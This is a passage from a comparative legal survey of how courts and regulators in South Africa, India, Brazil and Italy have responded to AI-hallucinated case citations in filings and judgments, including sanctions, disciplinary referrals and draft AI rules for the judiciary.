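In both High Court cases the false citations came from a junior member of the legal team, but the referral also covered others. Bezuidenhout held that a court should be able to treat an advocate's citation of a case as a tacit promise that the case exists. The advocate who appeared in court had made that promise without looking at any of the judgments. Whoever signed the notice of appeal and supervised the trainee could have caught the problem with "the most basic check" before the other side saw the document. The profession's code of conduct already makes attorneys responsible for proper control and supervision of their staff.

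The senior advocate in *Northbound* had a better excuse. He had joined a team with two competent juniors, had given the written argument only a "sense-check" before they filed it, and had prepared his speech separately. Smit acknowledged his apology but still referred the whole team. A sense-check tests whether an argument is coherent, and the invented cases fitted the argument because the tool had produced them to support it. The senior's reputation is also the one most likely to persuade a busy judge that a citation needs no checking.

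Smit also quoted the warning in *Ayinde*, an English judgment then less than a month old, that leaders of the profession must take practical measures to make lawyers comply.

### 2026: invented law in the rulings themselves

The South African judgments of 2026 mostly concern decision-makers rather than lawyers. In three of them, the suspect citations appeared in a decision.

In July, in *Molawa v Matjhabeng Local Municipality*, Judge Allen-Yaman of the Labour Court stopped a disciplinary hearing against three municipal employees until a court could review two of the chairperson's rulings. Moyo (2026), in *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts*, reports that the rulings seemed to rest on legal authorities that did not exist or that the chairperson had cited inaccurately.

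On 31 July three High Court judges in Johannesburg decided an appeal between divorced parents over their children's school. Shortly before the hearing, the father's lawyers listed eleven discrepancies in the judgment under appeal, which an acting judge had written. (Acting judges are usually practising lawyers who sit for a limited term.) The mother's lawyers and the senior librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates agreed with the list.

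Most of the errors were real case names with the wrong references, or quotations pieced together from other judgments. The acting judge also cited a case that did not exist, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, in five paragraphs. He attributed some of the wrong references to the mother's junior advocate, but both sides told the appeal court that the advocate had supplied none of them.

In *FJL v TGO*, Justice Wright (2026) wrote for himself and one colleague that the order was correct and that he did not need to discuss AI. Justice Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately about the citations. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation, at least for *Lubbe*, but made no finding because the acting judge had not had a chance to answer.

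The parties agreed that the errors did not make the order void. Opperman therefore reconsidered the facts under the real law and reached the same result, so the children stayed at their school. She would have gone further if she had been able to conclude that a machine had really made the decision. She wrote that a decision by a machine would have infringed the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute.

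She had to work out who could discipline an acting judge. The judicial complaints body has some power over acting judges, but that power is hard to use once the term has ended, and the constitution provides no way of removing them. Not reappointing the person puts nothing on the public record. Because an acting judge stays enrolled as a lawyer, however, the Legal Practice Council can act before, during and after the appointment, so she sent it the judgment. She considered invented citations worse in a judgment than in a lawyer's argument, because no opponent checks a judge's work before it takes effect.

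In October the Labour Court considered an arbitrator's ruling that let six former employees of the South African Post Office pursue unfair dismissal claims, although the Post Office was in business rescue, which protects a failing company from legal proceedings. The arbitrator, a commissioner of the state body that arbitrates labour disputes, had relied on a Constitutional Court judgment. *Labour Court Slams CCMA Commissioner for Relying On AI Hallucination* (Broughton, 2026) reports that the reference given for that judgment belonged to a case about spousal visas.

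Acting Judge Sean Snyman halted the arbitration and called the ruling a "nullity". The business rescue barred the claims, and would have done so even if the commissioner had cited only real cases. Snyman also said that arbitrators may use AI for research, but must check that each judgment exists and read it to confirm that the AI output matches what the court decided.

Another judge voluntarily disclosed using AI. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, a dispute over a repossessed Mercedes decided in August, Judge Wentzel-Thompson asked ChatGPT to reconcile the customer's payments with the bank's ledger, checked the result and said so in the judgment. The reconciliation counted against the customer, who had argued that the bank never credited some of his payments. Because the judgment shows the calculations, he can at least challenge the arithmetic on appeal.

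### What the Council, the Law Society and the judiciary have done

The Legal Practice Council held a webinar on AI in legal research in August 2025 because of the growing number of fake citations. It also added technology training to the syllabus of the 2026 admission examination. Neither the University of Oxford's guide nor the Law Society's bulletin of August 2026 mentions a disciplinary outcome from the referrals in *Mavundla* and *Northbound*. The Council may have closed the cases without publicity, but then other lawyers could not learn from the outcomes.

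The Law Society of South Africa, which represents the profession, set up an AI committee in October 2025 to write ethical guidelines. In its August bulletin, *The Changing Legal Landscape* (2026), the society acknowledged that the Legal Practice Act and the Council's code and rules do not mention AI, and that no binding authority or general guidelines existed. It promised its own guidelines "in the upcoming months" and advised lawyers, until then, to check every citation and quotation against the primary source and to keep client information out of public AI tools unless they had safeguards or had anonymised it.

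The judiciary so far has only a draft on judges' use of AI, which the Office of the Chief Justice had released for comment by April 2026. Under its main terms, as described in the University of Oxford's guide, judges would not be allowed to use AI to evaluate evidence, assess witnesses, apply the law or write substantive legal reasoning. They could use it to summarise, transcribe, translate and format, if a person checked the result.

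According to the same guide, the draft would also require disclosure of any generative AI tool that contributed materially to a court filing or official judicial publication, and of what the tool did. For lawyers' filings, this would be a requirement like that of Canada's Federal Court, although a policy that judges adopt for themselves may need a court rule or directive to bind anyone else.

The draft policy was still not final on 7 October, according to Mawson. A judges' conference in July had asked a committee to finish it, and a High Court judge said in early October that people had raised concerns about governance and data security. Judges already have Microsoft Copilot, which comes with their office software. A final policy would have to settle how to treat cases like *Masina*, because reconciling payments looks clerical but can also be a way of evaluating evidence.

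In April 2026, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) for comment. The minister withdrew it later that month after it emerged that AI had generated the draft and that it cited sources that do not exist.

### What judgments can and cannot do

Judges needed no new powers to deal with hallucinated authorities. They applied the duty not to mislead the court to careless lawyers as well as dishonest ones, extended it to supervisors, and required arbitrators to read what they cite. They could also draw quickly on foreign judgments, as Smit did with *Ayinde*. The law firm ENSafrica interprets the two High Court referrals as a signal that relying on hallucinated authorities may be professional misconduct rather than just carelessness.

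But these judgments do not bind every South African court. *Mavundla* did not bind Smit, who sat in another province and chose to endorse it. None of the decisions comes from the Supreme Court of Appeal or the Constitutional Court, whose rulings would bind every judge in the country.

Bezuidenhout's remark, read literally, condemns all legal research with AI, whereas Opperman and Snyman accept it if somebody verifies the results. Nobody overruled Bezuidenhout, so a cautious attorney cannot be sure which view the next judge will take. Statements in the judgments also change as later judges repeat them. According to Broughton, Snyman said that Opperman had called for "zero tolerance" in a case where an acting judge "was found" to have used AI hallucinations. Opperman had made no such finding, and "zero tolerance" comes from an Indian judgment that she quoted but did not follow.

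The bigger limit is that judges can rule only on what comes before them. The South African cases deal mainly with invented precedents and barely address evidence. They leave open whether a witness may use a chatbot to reword her affidavit and whether an expert must disclose that AI analysed his data, questions that New South Wales and Ireland settled in a few paragraphs. Attorneys can fall back on general duties of honesty and care, but witnesses have no professional code and are unlikely to know judgments such as *Mavundla*.

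## India: fabricated precedents in filings and in judgments

Invented cases have appeared in judges' decisions in India, as in South Africa. India's Supreme Court, whose rulings bind every other court in the country, has gone further than South Africa's courts in setting out the consequences. In February 2026 it called reliance on such cases misconduct, and in July it held that a decision based on them does not count as a decision. Its rules on how lawyers, litigants and judges may use AI are still in draft.

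### Four judgments that did not exist

*Gummadi Usha Rani v Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* began as a suit for an injunction in a property dispute in the state of Andhra Pradesh. The trial court appointed a lawyer, known as an advocate commissioner, to inspect the property and report on its physical features. The defendants objected to the report, but the judge dismissed their objections, citing four judgments that do not exist.

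The references looked ordinary. *Gajanan v Ramdas*, for example, was cited as (2015) 6 SCC 223, which should lead to page 223 of a volume of *Supreme Court Cases*, a series of law reports. Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* that a litigant had cited the four cases. The higher courts seem to have thought the judge had used AI, since the Supreme Court's order describes the trial court as "deploying" the fake judgments.

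The defendants took the order to the Andhra Pradesh High Court, which realised that AI had generated the judgments, according to Verdictum's *Supreme Court Takes Note Of Use Of Fake AI-Generated Precedents*. The High Court told trial judges to prefer "actual intelligence over artificial intelligence" and to take great care when they use AI tools in their rulings. It then considered the case on its merits, agreed with the trial court's result and dismissed the petition. Appeal courts usually do this when a judge has given a bad reason for a correct result, because a second hearing would take up both sides' time without changing the outcome.

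On 27 February 2026 Justices P. S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe of the Supreme Court took up the case. They declared that a decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, and that "legal consequence shall follow". They sought responses from the government's two senior law officers and from the Bar Council of India, the statutory regulator of the country's advocates. They also appointed a senior advocate, Shyam Divan, to assist the Court.

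When a judge makes an error, a higher court corrects it and the judge carries on, whereas misconduct is a matter for discipline. The order did not specify who would discipline the trial judge, or whether the ruling could stand. It only suspended the ruling's practical effect, by telling the trial court not to rely on the commissioner's report while the case was before the Supreme Court.

### Six authorities in an insolvency case

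The same two judges of the Supreme Court of India answered the second question on 2 July 2026, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). The bank had lent money to a utilities company, and Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed the loans. When the borrower defaulted, the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against the guarantor. The tribunal did so in August 2024.

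Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel Infraprojects, appealed, arguing that a corporate restructuring had moved the company's liabilities elsewhere and that a later loan letter had not mentioned the guarantee. The appeal tribunal rejected her arguments in September 2025 because a clause in the guarantee deed kept the guarantee in force after a merger. It also listed six judgments that the first tribunal had relied on, without noticing anything wrong with them.

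Singh's counsel told the Supreme Court that the judgments were fake, and the justices checked all six themselves.

| Authority the tribunal cited | What the Supreme Court found |
|---|---|
| *State Bank of India v Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure* | The reference belongs to a case with a different name, and the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *Everest Kento Cylinders v Union of India* | The reference is correct, but the quoted paragraph does not exist |
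| *Canara Bank v N.G. Subbaraya Setty* | The reference is correct, but the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *ICICI Bank v Urban Infrastructure Real Estate* | The citation does not exist |
| *V.S. Dempo v Reliance Communications* | The citation does not exist |
| *Sarbjit Singh v Union Bank of India* | The citation does not exist |

Looking up the references would have exposed four of the six, but exposing the other two required opening a real judgment and looking for the cited paragraph.

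The bank said in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited any of these cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. If so, neither side had a chance to test the cases before the tribunal ruled.

The Court declared "zero tolerance" for lawyers and judges who cite or rely on hallucinated precedents. It compared their effect on the law to a release of methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. It also said the judgment does not restrict the rightful use of AI.

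### What becomes of the tainted decision

The Andhra Pradesh High Court disregarded the fake cases, considered whether the result was right without them, and let it stand. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*. It held that a decision based on hallucinated precedent is "no decision in the eyes of law", whether the material had a direct or an indirect bearing on it. A court must set the decision aside even if only "an iota" of such material entered the process. The Supreme Court set aside both tribunals' orders, expressed no opinion on who was right, and sent the bank's application back to the first tribunal to decide again, preferably within two weeks.

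The order in *Gummadi* dealt with the conduct of whoever relies on a fake judgment but left open whether the ruling was valid. *Pooja Ramesh Singh* settled that question. It does not mention *Gummadi*, but its rule would plainly undo the trial court's order there. Its effect on the High Court's decision is less clear, because the High Court did not rely on the fake judgments but upheld a ruling that, on the Supreme Court's later view, did not legally exist.

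The Court defended the strict rule as a way to protect the integrity of judging. A more practical argument for the rule is that nobody can reliably tell how much an invented case contributed to a decision. Judges often do their research before they have made up their minds, and a chatbot that supplies six supporting authorities can make a doubtful point look settled. A judge who then writes that the outcome was obvious anyway may believe this because of the fake cases.

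But the rule can be hard on people who did nothing wrong. The bank had held its order for 22 months and, by its account, had cited nothing false. The appeal tribunal had also relied on a clause in the guarantee deed, a reason that did not depend on the fake cases. If the first tribunal reads that clause the same way, the parties will have argued the point again with the same result. Taken literally, the word "iota" would also undo a long trial because of one invented citation on an undisputed point. Losing parties now have a strong reason to check every citation in a judgment, which is useful, but some will do it mainly to cause delay.

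South Africa's High Court was more lenient four weeks later in *FJL v TGO*, where it let the order about the children's school stand despite the false citations. Under the Indian rule, the parents would have had to argue the matter again before another judge.

The scope of the Indian rule is also uncertain, because the judgment refers sometimes to AI-generated material and sometimes to anything "fake". A typing mistake in a reference is presumably neither. But the first case in the table has a real reference and the wrong name, which could be a human error, and only the invented paragraph makes AI the more likely explanation. Without a quotation, a court would have little evidence of whether AI caused the wrong name.

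The Court was also more lenient with judges in July than in February. It said that an advocate who cites AI-generated precedents without verification commits misconduct, while a judge who relies on fake ones commits "a serious lapse". It told the Bar Council to prescribe discipline for advocates but gave no directions about the tribunal members whose own research had apparently caused the problem. It explained that courts implicitly trust lawyers who cite precedents and that having to authenticate every citation would be a hardship. That reasoning applies to most cases, but by the bank's account no lawyer had cited the fake precedents in this one.

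### Invented cases from the parties

Indian courts had already faced the more usual problem of parties citing fake case law. In September 2025, according to Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents*, the Delhi High Court dealt with a citation to a real judgment that quoted paragraphs that do not appear in it.

The best-documented costs order came from the Bombay High Court on 7 January 2026, in a rent dispute involving Heart and Soul Entertainment. A company director had filed written submissions that cited *Jyoti v Elegant Associates* without giving a reference or a copy. Justice M. M. Sathaye and his law clerks searched for the case but could not find it. He thought a tool like ChatGPT had written the submissions, partly because they contained green tick-boxes, bullet points and a lot of repetition. He ordered the director to pay 50,000 rupees (several hundred US dollars) to a medical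 fund for the court's employees. He also warned that if an advocate did the same, he might refer them to the Bar Council.

Free Press Journal describes this order and a 50,000-rupee penalty for a "non-existing" judgment as separate cases, but they appear to be the same case. It also quotes the judge as saying that using an AI tool to aid research "is welcome", provided the user checks that the material is genuine and relevant.

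The director asked the Supreme Court to remove the criticism, saying he had never cited the case. In March two other justices, Rajesh Bindal and Vijay Bishnoi, removed the criticism as "a matter of indulgence" without deciding whether he had cited it. Bakshi (2026) reports in *Menace Of Citing AI-Generated Fake Judgments Rampant Not Just In India* that they also called the "menace" rampant in courts throughout the world. *Law and Other Things* treats their order as a ruling that lawyers who cite invented cases commit professional misconduct. Bakshi reports that the order contained only a warning and that the ruling on advocates came in July.

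Courts have applied zero tolerance flexibly in practice. In *Deepak Raheja v Omkara*, decided on 15 October 2026, the owners' side in a dispute over two insolvent luxury hotel companies gave the Supreme Court a compilation of judgments that its opponents said was full of non-existent, AI-generated cases. The advocate-on-record, the lawyer authorised to file documents in that court, blamed the clients entirely. A senior advocate then accepted responsibility and asked for forgiveness.

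Justices Dipankar Datta and Augustine George Masih criticised the lawyer for trying to shift the blame. But Thyagarajan, in *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments*, reports that they first proposed ordering the appellants to pay costs, and dropped the idea after learning that the first appellant had died. The judgment did not identify the disputed cases or make a separate finding that AI had produced any of them. The Court dismissed the appeals on their merits. The result suggests that sanctions are not automatic.

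### The Bar Council's committee

At a hearing in *Gummadi* on 5 May 2026, Justices Narasimha and Aradhe asked the Bar Council to set up an expert committee to report on AI in court proceedings, but made no formal order. Shrivastava reports that they objected to parties who rely on AI and then simply apologise. They also asked who is responsible when research on the judge's side produces a non-existent judgment.

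The justices attributed the problem partly to India's lack of "sovereign" language models. A domestic model might help with confidentiality, but it would not stop hallucinations by itself. The South African lawyers in *Northbound* got hallucinated output from a tool sold as a specialist in local law.

The Bar Council set out its position in reply to a question from Parliament, as Choudhury reported in *Can lawyers face action for AI-generated fake citations?* on 4 June. Advocates may use AI for research, drafting, summaries and transcription, but they must check every statute, precedent and quotation against an authoritative source. They cannot blame the software for a false filing, because the machine "neither signs the pleading nor owes duties to the court". The reply restates duties that advocates already had and does not specify what penalty they should expect.

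In July the Supreme Court turned its request into a direction that the Council form a committee, write a guiding principle to prevent fake citations and prescribe disciplinary action for violations. The Court set no deadline, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign of a report, a draft norm or a scale of penalties from the committee. Until one appears, an advocate is in much the same position as an English barrister before *Ayinde*, with a clear duty but little indication of the penalty for breaching it.

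### Limits on judges' own use of AI

According to *Law and Other Things*, Kerala's High Court in 2025 became the first in India to adopt a formal, binding AI policy for lower courts. The policy covers district court judges and everyone who works for them, including interns and law clerks. Clause 4.6 forbids them to use AI to arrive at any finding or judgment. They must check AI results against official databases or face disciplinary action under the state's civil service law.

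According to a Chambers and Partners article on Indian court policies, the Kerala High Court's policy prohibits generative AI in drafting judgments, requires a person to countersign all AI output and restricts where the data may be stored. Chambers and Partners considers this the most conservative approach among the High Courts it discusses. The Bombay High Court has concentrated on transcribing hearings and running a chatbot for litigants, while the Gujarat High Court uses AI to manage its docket and steer cases towards settlement procedures.

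Kerala also requires its courts to record witnesses' testimony with an AI transcription tool called Adalat AI, the Hindi newspaper Jagran reported on 24 November 2026. Judges there are not allowed to let AI reach a finding, but transcription tools can add words that nobody said. A judge could therefore still base a finding on an invented sentence, unless the witness or a lawyer noticed it in the transcript.

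On 6 June 2026 the High Court of Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh directed judicial officers to verify every AI-generated citation independently before using it in an order, as LiveLaw's *AI Cannot Replace Judicial Verification* (2026) reported. The direction addresses the error in *Gummadi* without forbidding AI research.

The Supreme Court's research centre had already recommended something similar for the whole country. Its November 2025 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, says that judges and their staff must independently verify any summary, list of precedents or legal principle that an AI tool produces. *Law and Other Things* objects that the paper gives no standard method for verification, and that neither it nor the Kerala policy covers the documents that lawyers file.

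### The draft regulations and their audit duty

The Supreme Court's AI Committee published draft rules for all Indian courts and tribunals on 3 June 2026. Justice Narasimha, who sat on both fake-precedent decisions, chairs the committee, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court Justice PS Narasimha to chair reconstituted AI Intelligence Committee*. The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would prohibit any judicial outcome that rests on AI alone. Courts could not use AI to score the risk that a defendant will flee or reoffend, or to judge whether a witness is credible. A judge could not excuse a wrong decision by blaming an AI hallucination.

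Regulation 38 would require courts to audit all of their AI systems at least once a year, on technical, legal and ethical grounds. The audits would have to take place in-house, and courts could not share source code, algorithms or datasets with outsiders for an audit elsewhere.

Chambers and Partners doubts that Indian courts have the technical staff to audit AI systems every year, particularly generative ones. It cites a February 2026 report for the United Nations Development Programme, which found that Indian courts' adoption of AI was largely ad hoc, poorly documented and driven by individual enthusiasts. Requiring in-house audits protects confidential data but worsens the staff shortage, since a court could not send a system to a university or specialist firm for testing. Audits would also not catch a judge who consults a public chatbot without approval.

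The draft requires courts to take reasonable care to check AI output before they use it, but the officer responsible for the tool may waive the check by recording reasons in writing. If that exception extends to legal research, it contradicts the judgment that Narasimha's bench delivered a month later, because an officer who had good reasons for skipping the check could still produce a ruling that the law treats as no decision.

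The draft would require parties and lawyers to file a declaration or certificate with any document, pleading or piece of evidence they used an AI tool to prepare. The court could then ask which system they used, how much it contributed and how they checked the result. The definition of AI includes ordinary software with AI features, so a lawyer who accepts a word processor's suggestion might have to make the declaration. Chambers and Partners objects that this would cover routine, low-risk uses, and prefers Singapore's approach of disclosure on request. Few people comply with even the narrower requirement of Canada's Federal Court.

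The Supreme Court took comments on the draft until 15 July, after extending its first deadline. The association of advocates-on-record urged caution about using AI in the judicial system, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026). Jagran still described the rules as a draft on 24 November. The chief justice of each High Court would choose when the final version takes effect in that court and the courts below it.

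### Checking citations before filing

Indian judges, especially in the district courts, have little time to check for fake citations. *Law and Other Things* counts 49 million pending cases in India, more than 43 million of them in district courts. It cites a study of more than 1,700 of these courts in which the median workload was 4,270 cases per judge per year, and calculates that this leaves 14 to 17 minutes for each case on a hearing day. At five minutes each, finding and reading six authorities, the number the tribunal cited in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, would take half an hour. Few litigants can afford to appeal to a High Court, so a district judge's mistake is often final.

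The article concludes that somebody must check citations before they reach the judge, and it proposes two reforms:

- The Bar Council would require a certificate with every written submission that cites case law. Each citation would have to come from an approved database, such as SCC Online, Manupatra or Indian Kanoon, and carry a reference that the database generated. Courts would refuse submissions with citations that no approved database could produce.
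- The courts' electronic filing system would look up each case automatically and search the judgment for any quoted paragraph. A mismatch would not block the filing, but the judge would see a warning before the hearing.

The second proposal addresses much of the objection that district courts lack the means, because a computer would do the work without needing a language model. It could also detect invented paragraphs in real judgments, which a certificate of authenticity like Ontario's may not cover. India already has some of the infrastructure. The filing portal serves more than 5,187 court establishments and had received about 9.2 million cases by September 2025, and the Supreme Court has tested AI that finds defects in filings.

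But 9.2 million is small compared with the number of pending cases, so many documents would probably never pass through the portal. An exact text search would have difficulty matching a quotation that a lawyer has translated into a local language, and it cannot check whether a real passage supports the argument. Databases also have gaps, so a warning that a judge can overrule is sensible, whereas the certificate rule would turn away a genuine but obscure case. The Bar Council has authority only over advocates, so its rule would not bind people who represent themselves.

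The Supreme Court's draft oddly puts a verification rule in its definition of generative AI. Under it, nobody may file such content in any court without disclosing its origin and verifying it through "a designated centralised mechanism". A separate authority would set the standards. The draft does not specify how long verification would take, or what a litigant with an urgent application should do. If a central office had to examine every AI-assisted document, it would need far more staff than the audits would.

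Both schemes check the parties' filings. The false authorities in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* apparently came from the tribunal's own research, so software would have caught them only if the tribunal had run it on its draft order.

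## Brazil and Italy: national rules in civil-law systems

Brazil and Italy have national rules on AI in the justice system, while India has only draft rules. Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, adopted a resolution in March 2025, and Italy's parliament passed a law in September 2025. Neither requires lawyers to tell the court that AI helped write a filing.

Brazil and Italy have civil-law systems, in which judges start from a code enacted by the legislature rather than from earlier judgments. A judge in Milan deciding whether a landlord can keep a deposit looks first at the Civil Code, and consults earlier rulings mainly to see how other courts have read it. Judges in both countries usually don't have to follow earlier rulings, although Brazil's procedural code obliges them to follow some decisions of the highest courts. Procedure is also set out in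 a code, so individual courts seldom issue practice directions. New rules come from the legislature or from a council that governs the judiciary.

An invented case can do less harm where the judge can check the argument against a code. But Italian and Brazilian lawyers routinely cite judgments, and when a cited judgment doesn't exist, someone still has to search for it.

### What Resolution 615 allows Brazilian judges to delegate

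A 2004 constitutional amendment created Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ). According to *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2026), the CNJ grew from a disciplinary inspectorate into a body that also plans and regulates the courts' work. Its members include judges, prosecutors, lawyers and representatives of civil society. Its rules bind every Brazilian court except the Federal Supreme Court.

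The CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) replaced a 2020 resolution that predated the spread of generative AI. It took effect 120 days after publication and sorts the courts' AI systems by risk.

| Risk | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Predicting from personality traits whether someone will reoffend; ranking people by social behaviour to judge whether their testimony is plausible; recognising emotions from biometric data | Courts may not develop or use the system |
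| High | Weighing evidence; classifying facts as a crime; reaching conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts, including the amount of damages | Allowed with an impact assessment, regular audits and continuous monitoring |
| Low | Transcribing hearings; summarising documents; finding relevant precedents; drafting text for a ruling on the judge's instructions | Allowed with human supervision and periodic review |

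The boundary between the last two classes can depend on the prompt. A judge who decides that a worker's overtime claim succeeds and asks a chatbot to write up the reasons is using it for low-risk drafting. If she uploads the same file and asks whether the claim succeeds and how much the worker should get, the use is high-risk. The distinction is sensible, but a model that writes up her reasons may also add arguments and precedents she had not thought of, which can influence her decision before she signs it.

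Judges may use public chatbots as an aid, preferably through access that their court provides and monitors. If the court offers no suitable tool, a judge may subscribe privately after training. Nobody may use private or external systems for high-risk purposes, or enter sealed documents into them unless the documents are anonymised or technical safeguards protect the data. The judge must interpret, check and revise the output, and remains fully responsible for the decision and the information in it.

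The resolution doesn't settle what happens to a ruling that rests on an invented precedent. India's Supreme Court treats such a ruling as no decision at all. A national committee monitors compliance, but it cannot impose discipline and can only refer its findings to the body with power to act.

Parties may never learn that AI helped write the ruling in their case. Courts must explain in plain language when they use AI in services to the public, but each judge decides whether to mention its use in a judgment. The court's internal system must automatically log the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

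### Lawyers under the Brazilian rules

Resolution 615 treats lawyers, experts and litigants as "external users" who deal with the courts' AI systems and are entitled to information about them, but it does not regulate what parties file. The bar gets access to audit reports and two non-voting seats on the national committee. On lawyers' own use of AI, the *Cartilha para o uso ético da IA na prática jurídica*, a guide from the Rio de Janeiro bar (OAB-RJ), cites a 2024 recommendation by the national bar. Congress was still considering a general AI bill when OAB-RJ issued the guide.

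Judges therefore punish invented precedents under older rules on litigation. In 2026, the labour appeal court of Sergipe, a north-eastern state, fined a company after its lawyer used AI and cited invented precedents (Souto, 2026, *TRT multa empresa após advogada usar IA e inventar precedentes judiciais*). Brazil's labour code lets a court fine a party for bad-faith litigation, at more than 1% and less than 10% of the value of the claim.

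The court in Sergipe fined the client, who had presumably left the research to the lawyer. The bad-faith rule applies to parties, and the bar is responsible for disciplining lawyers. English courts can make the lawyer pay the wasted costs personally, which seems fairer when the client had no reason to suspect anything.

### Italy's Law 132

Italy's law of 23 September 2025 covers AI in many fields, including health care and employment. It took effect on 10 October 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132*, 2025). Article 13, which has two parts, applies to the intellectual professions, including law.

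First, professionals may use AI only for tasks that support their work, and human intellectual work must predominate. A lawyer who writes a brief and has a chatbot shorten it probably complies, while one who has a chatbot write the whole brief and reads it through once probably does not. But nobody outside the firm can easily tell how a brief was written, and the article sets no penalty.

Second, the professional must tell the client about the AI systems used, in language that is "clear, simple and exhaustive". The article does not specify when, or whether the disclosure must be in writing. A paragraph in the engagement letter might be enough if it names the tools and what they are for, but a stock sentence warning that the firm "may use AI" would probably not be exhaustive.

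The law also states in Article 3 that it creates no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the EU's AI Act. This probably does not cancel the duty to tell clients, though a lawyer might argue that it does. Article 3 seems to concern duties attached to the technology, whereas Article 13 regulates the relationship between a professional and a client.

Article 15 reserves to judges every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. It is much shorter than Brazil's scheme and leaves more open. An Italian judge who asks a chatbot which witness is more convincing, but then decides for herself, has arguably complied. In Brazil, her question would be a high-risk use of AI, for which judges may not use private chatbots.

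Italy also gives the government a role that Brazil leaves to the judiciary's own council. Until the AI Act is fully in force, the Ministry of Justice must authorise any testing or use of AI in the ordinary courts, after consulting the national agencies for digital affairs and cybersecurity. Italy's judicial council has issued recommendations on generative AI, which Longo (2026) discusses alongside the law in *Intelligenza artificiale generativa e giustizia*.

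The EU AI Act classifies as high-risk any AI system meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It does not govern how lawyers draft their filings. In *Tra algoritmi e organizzazione della giustizia*, Campo and Gaston examine what the Act's duties of AI literacy and human oversight mean for Italian court offices.

### Florence: invented judgments and no sanction

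Italian judges began dealing with AI in filings before Law 132. In a Florence case about counterfeit goods, a law firm asked ChatGPT for judgments and filed the results without checking them, according to FUTURAnetwork's *Viaggi nel futuro*. Some of the judgments did not exist, and others did not contain what the lawyer attributed to them.

The firm's side admitted the mistake and blamed AI. AteneoWeb's *Il tribunale di Firenze grazia la citazione di sentenze inventate da ChatGPT* reports that the other side asked for a sanction, arguing that the citations had influenced the judges' decision. The judges refused on 14 March 2025. They described a hallucination as an invented result that the AI may confirm as true when asked a second time. That part of the definition is useful because an English barrister later relied on such a confirmation.

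The request relied on Article 96 of the code of civil procedure, which penalises abusive litigation. Barbieri (2026), in *La responsabilità aggravata dell'avvocato per l'utilizzo acritico e meccanico dell'intelligenza artificiale*, explains the two routes that matter here:

- Under the first paragraph, a losing party who acted in bad faith or with gross negligence must compensate the other side, if that side asks for it.
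- Under the third paragraph, added in 2009, the judge may order the losing party to pay the other side a fair sum without any request. The text mentions neither harm nor fault, and courts disagree about whether bad faith or gross negligence is necessary.

The Florence judges held that the other side had not described any loss, even in general terms. They criticised the failure to check the citations but did not consider it an abuse of process. In its training slides, Turin's bar association, the Ordine degli Avvocati di Torino, gives as a further reason that the lead lawyer had not been grossly negligent.

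The first of these reasons depends on how the opponent argued its request. If its lawyers had recorded the hours they spent looking for the judgments, they could have described those hours as a loss. The second reason is harder to defend. A lawyer who files judgments without opening them has skipped the most basic part of the job, even if ChatGPT's convincing answers explain the error.

### Turin, Latina and the Court of Cassation

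Two courts imposed sanctions six months later for a different fault. On 16 September 2025 the Turin court ruled against a worker who had challenged a payment order from a social security body. Her claim, drafted "with the support of artificial intelligence", consisted of abstract citations, mostly irrelevant and in no logical order. The court found bad faith and ordered her to pay under the third paragraph of Article 96.

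On 23 September, the date of Law 132, the court in Latina described another social security claim in almost the same words as the Turin court. Neither court binds the other, but the Latina judge evidently found that wording persuasive. In Barbieri's account, both courts objected that the citations were useless, not that they were invented. Lawyers filed poorly organised briefs full of irrelevant law long before chatbots existed, so these rulings punish bad drafting as much as the use of AI.

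The Latina case had other defects. The claimant's power of attorney was invalid, and although the judge had ordered her and her lawyer to appear in person, she stayed away without good reason and her lawyer sent a substitute. The judge declared the claim inadmissible and made the lawyers, rather than the client, liable for the abuse. This was bold because Article 96 names only the losing party, but it may have been easier because the lawyers had no proper authority to bring the claim without a valid power of attorney.

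Sanctions seem to have become heavier in 2026. An Il Sole 24 Ore article, *Quattro sentenze fantasma e un conto da 30.000 euro*, links four phantom judgments to a bill of €30,000. In June the newspaper reported a ruling by the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil and criminal cases, that dealt with the subject at length for the first time.

The case concerned an order to demolish an illegally built property. The appeal court had rejected a request to revoke the order because it could not identify the applicant from the details given. The defence called the problem a minor error in the personal details and cited precedents. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Allucinazioni IA nel ricorso, si impenna la sanzione da pagare*, those precedents had never dealt with the question or stated the principles the lawyer attributed to them. The judges thought AI had probably produced the false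 accounts.

In Italy, a person whose criminal appeal is inadmissible usually has to pay a sum into a public fund for fines. The Constitutional Court held in 2000 that people who were not at fault should not have to pay. The Court of Cassation reasoned that citing invented precedents showed fault, because the lawyer had not checked the sources, and that it justified a higher sum. It ordered the appellant to pay €5,000.

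The lawyer seems to have been right about the general principle. Studio Cataldi's *L'utilizzo incontrollato dell'intelligenza artificiale al vaglio della Cassazione* reports that the court reaffirmed that small errors in personal details do not invalidate a request if the file makes clear who the person is. A proper search would probably have found real judgments supporting this.

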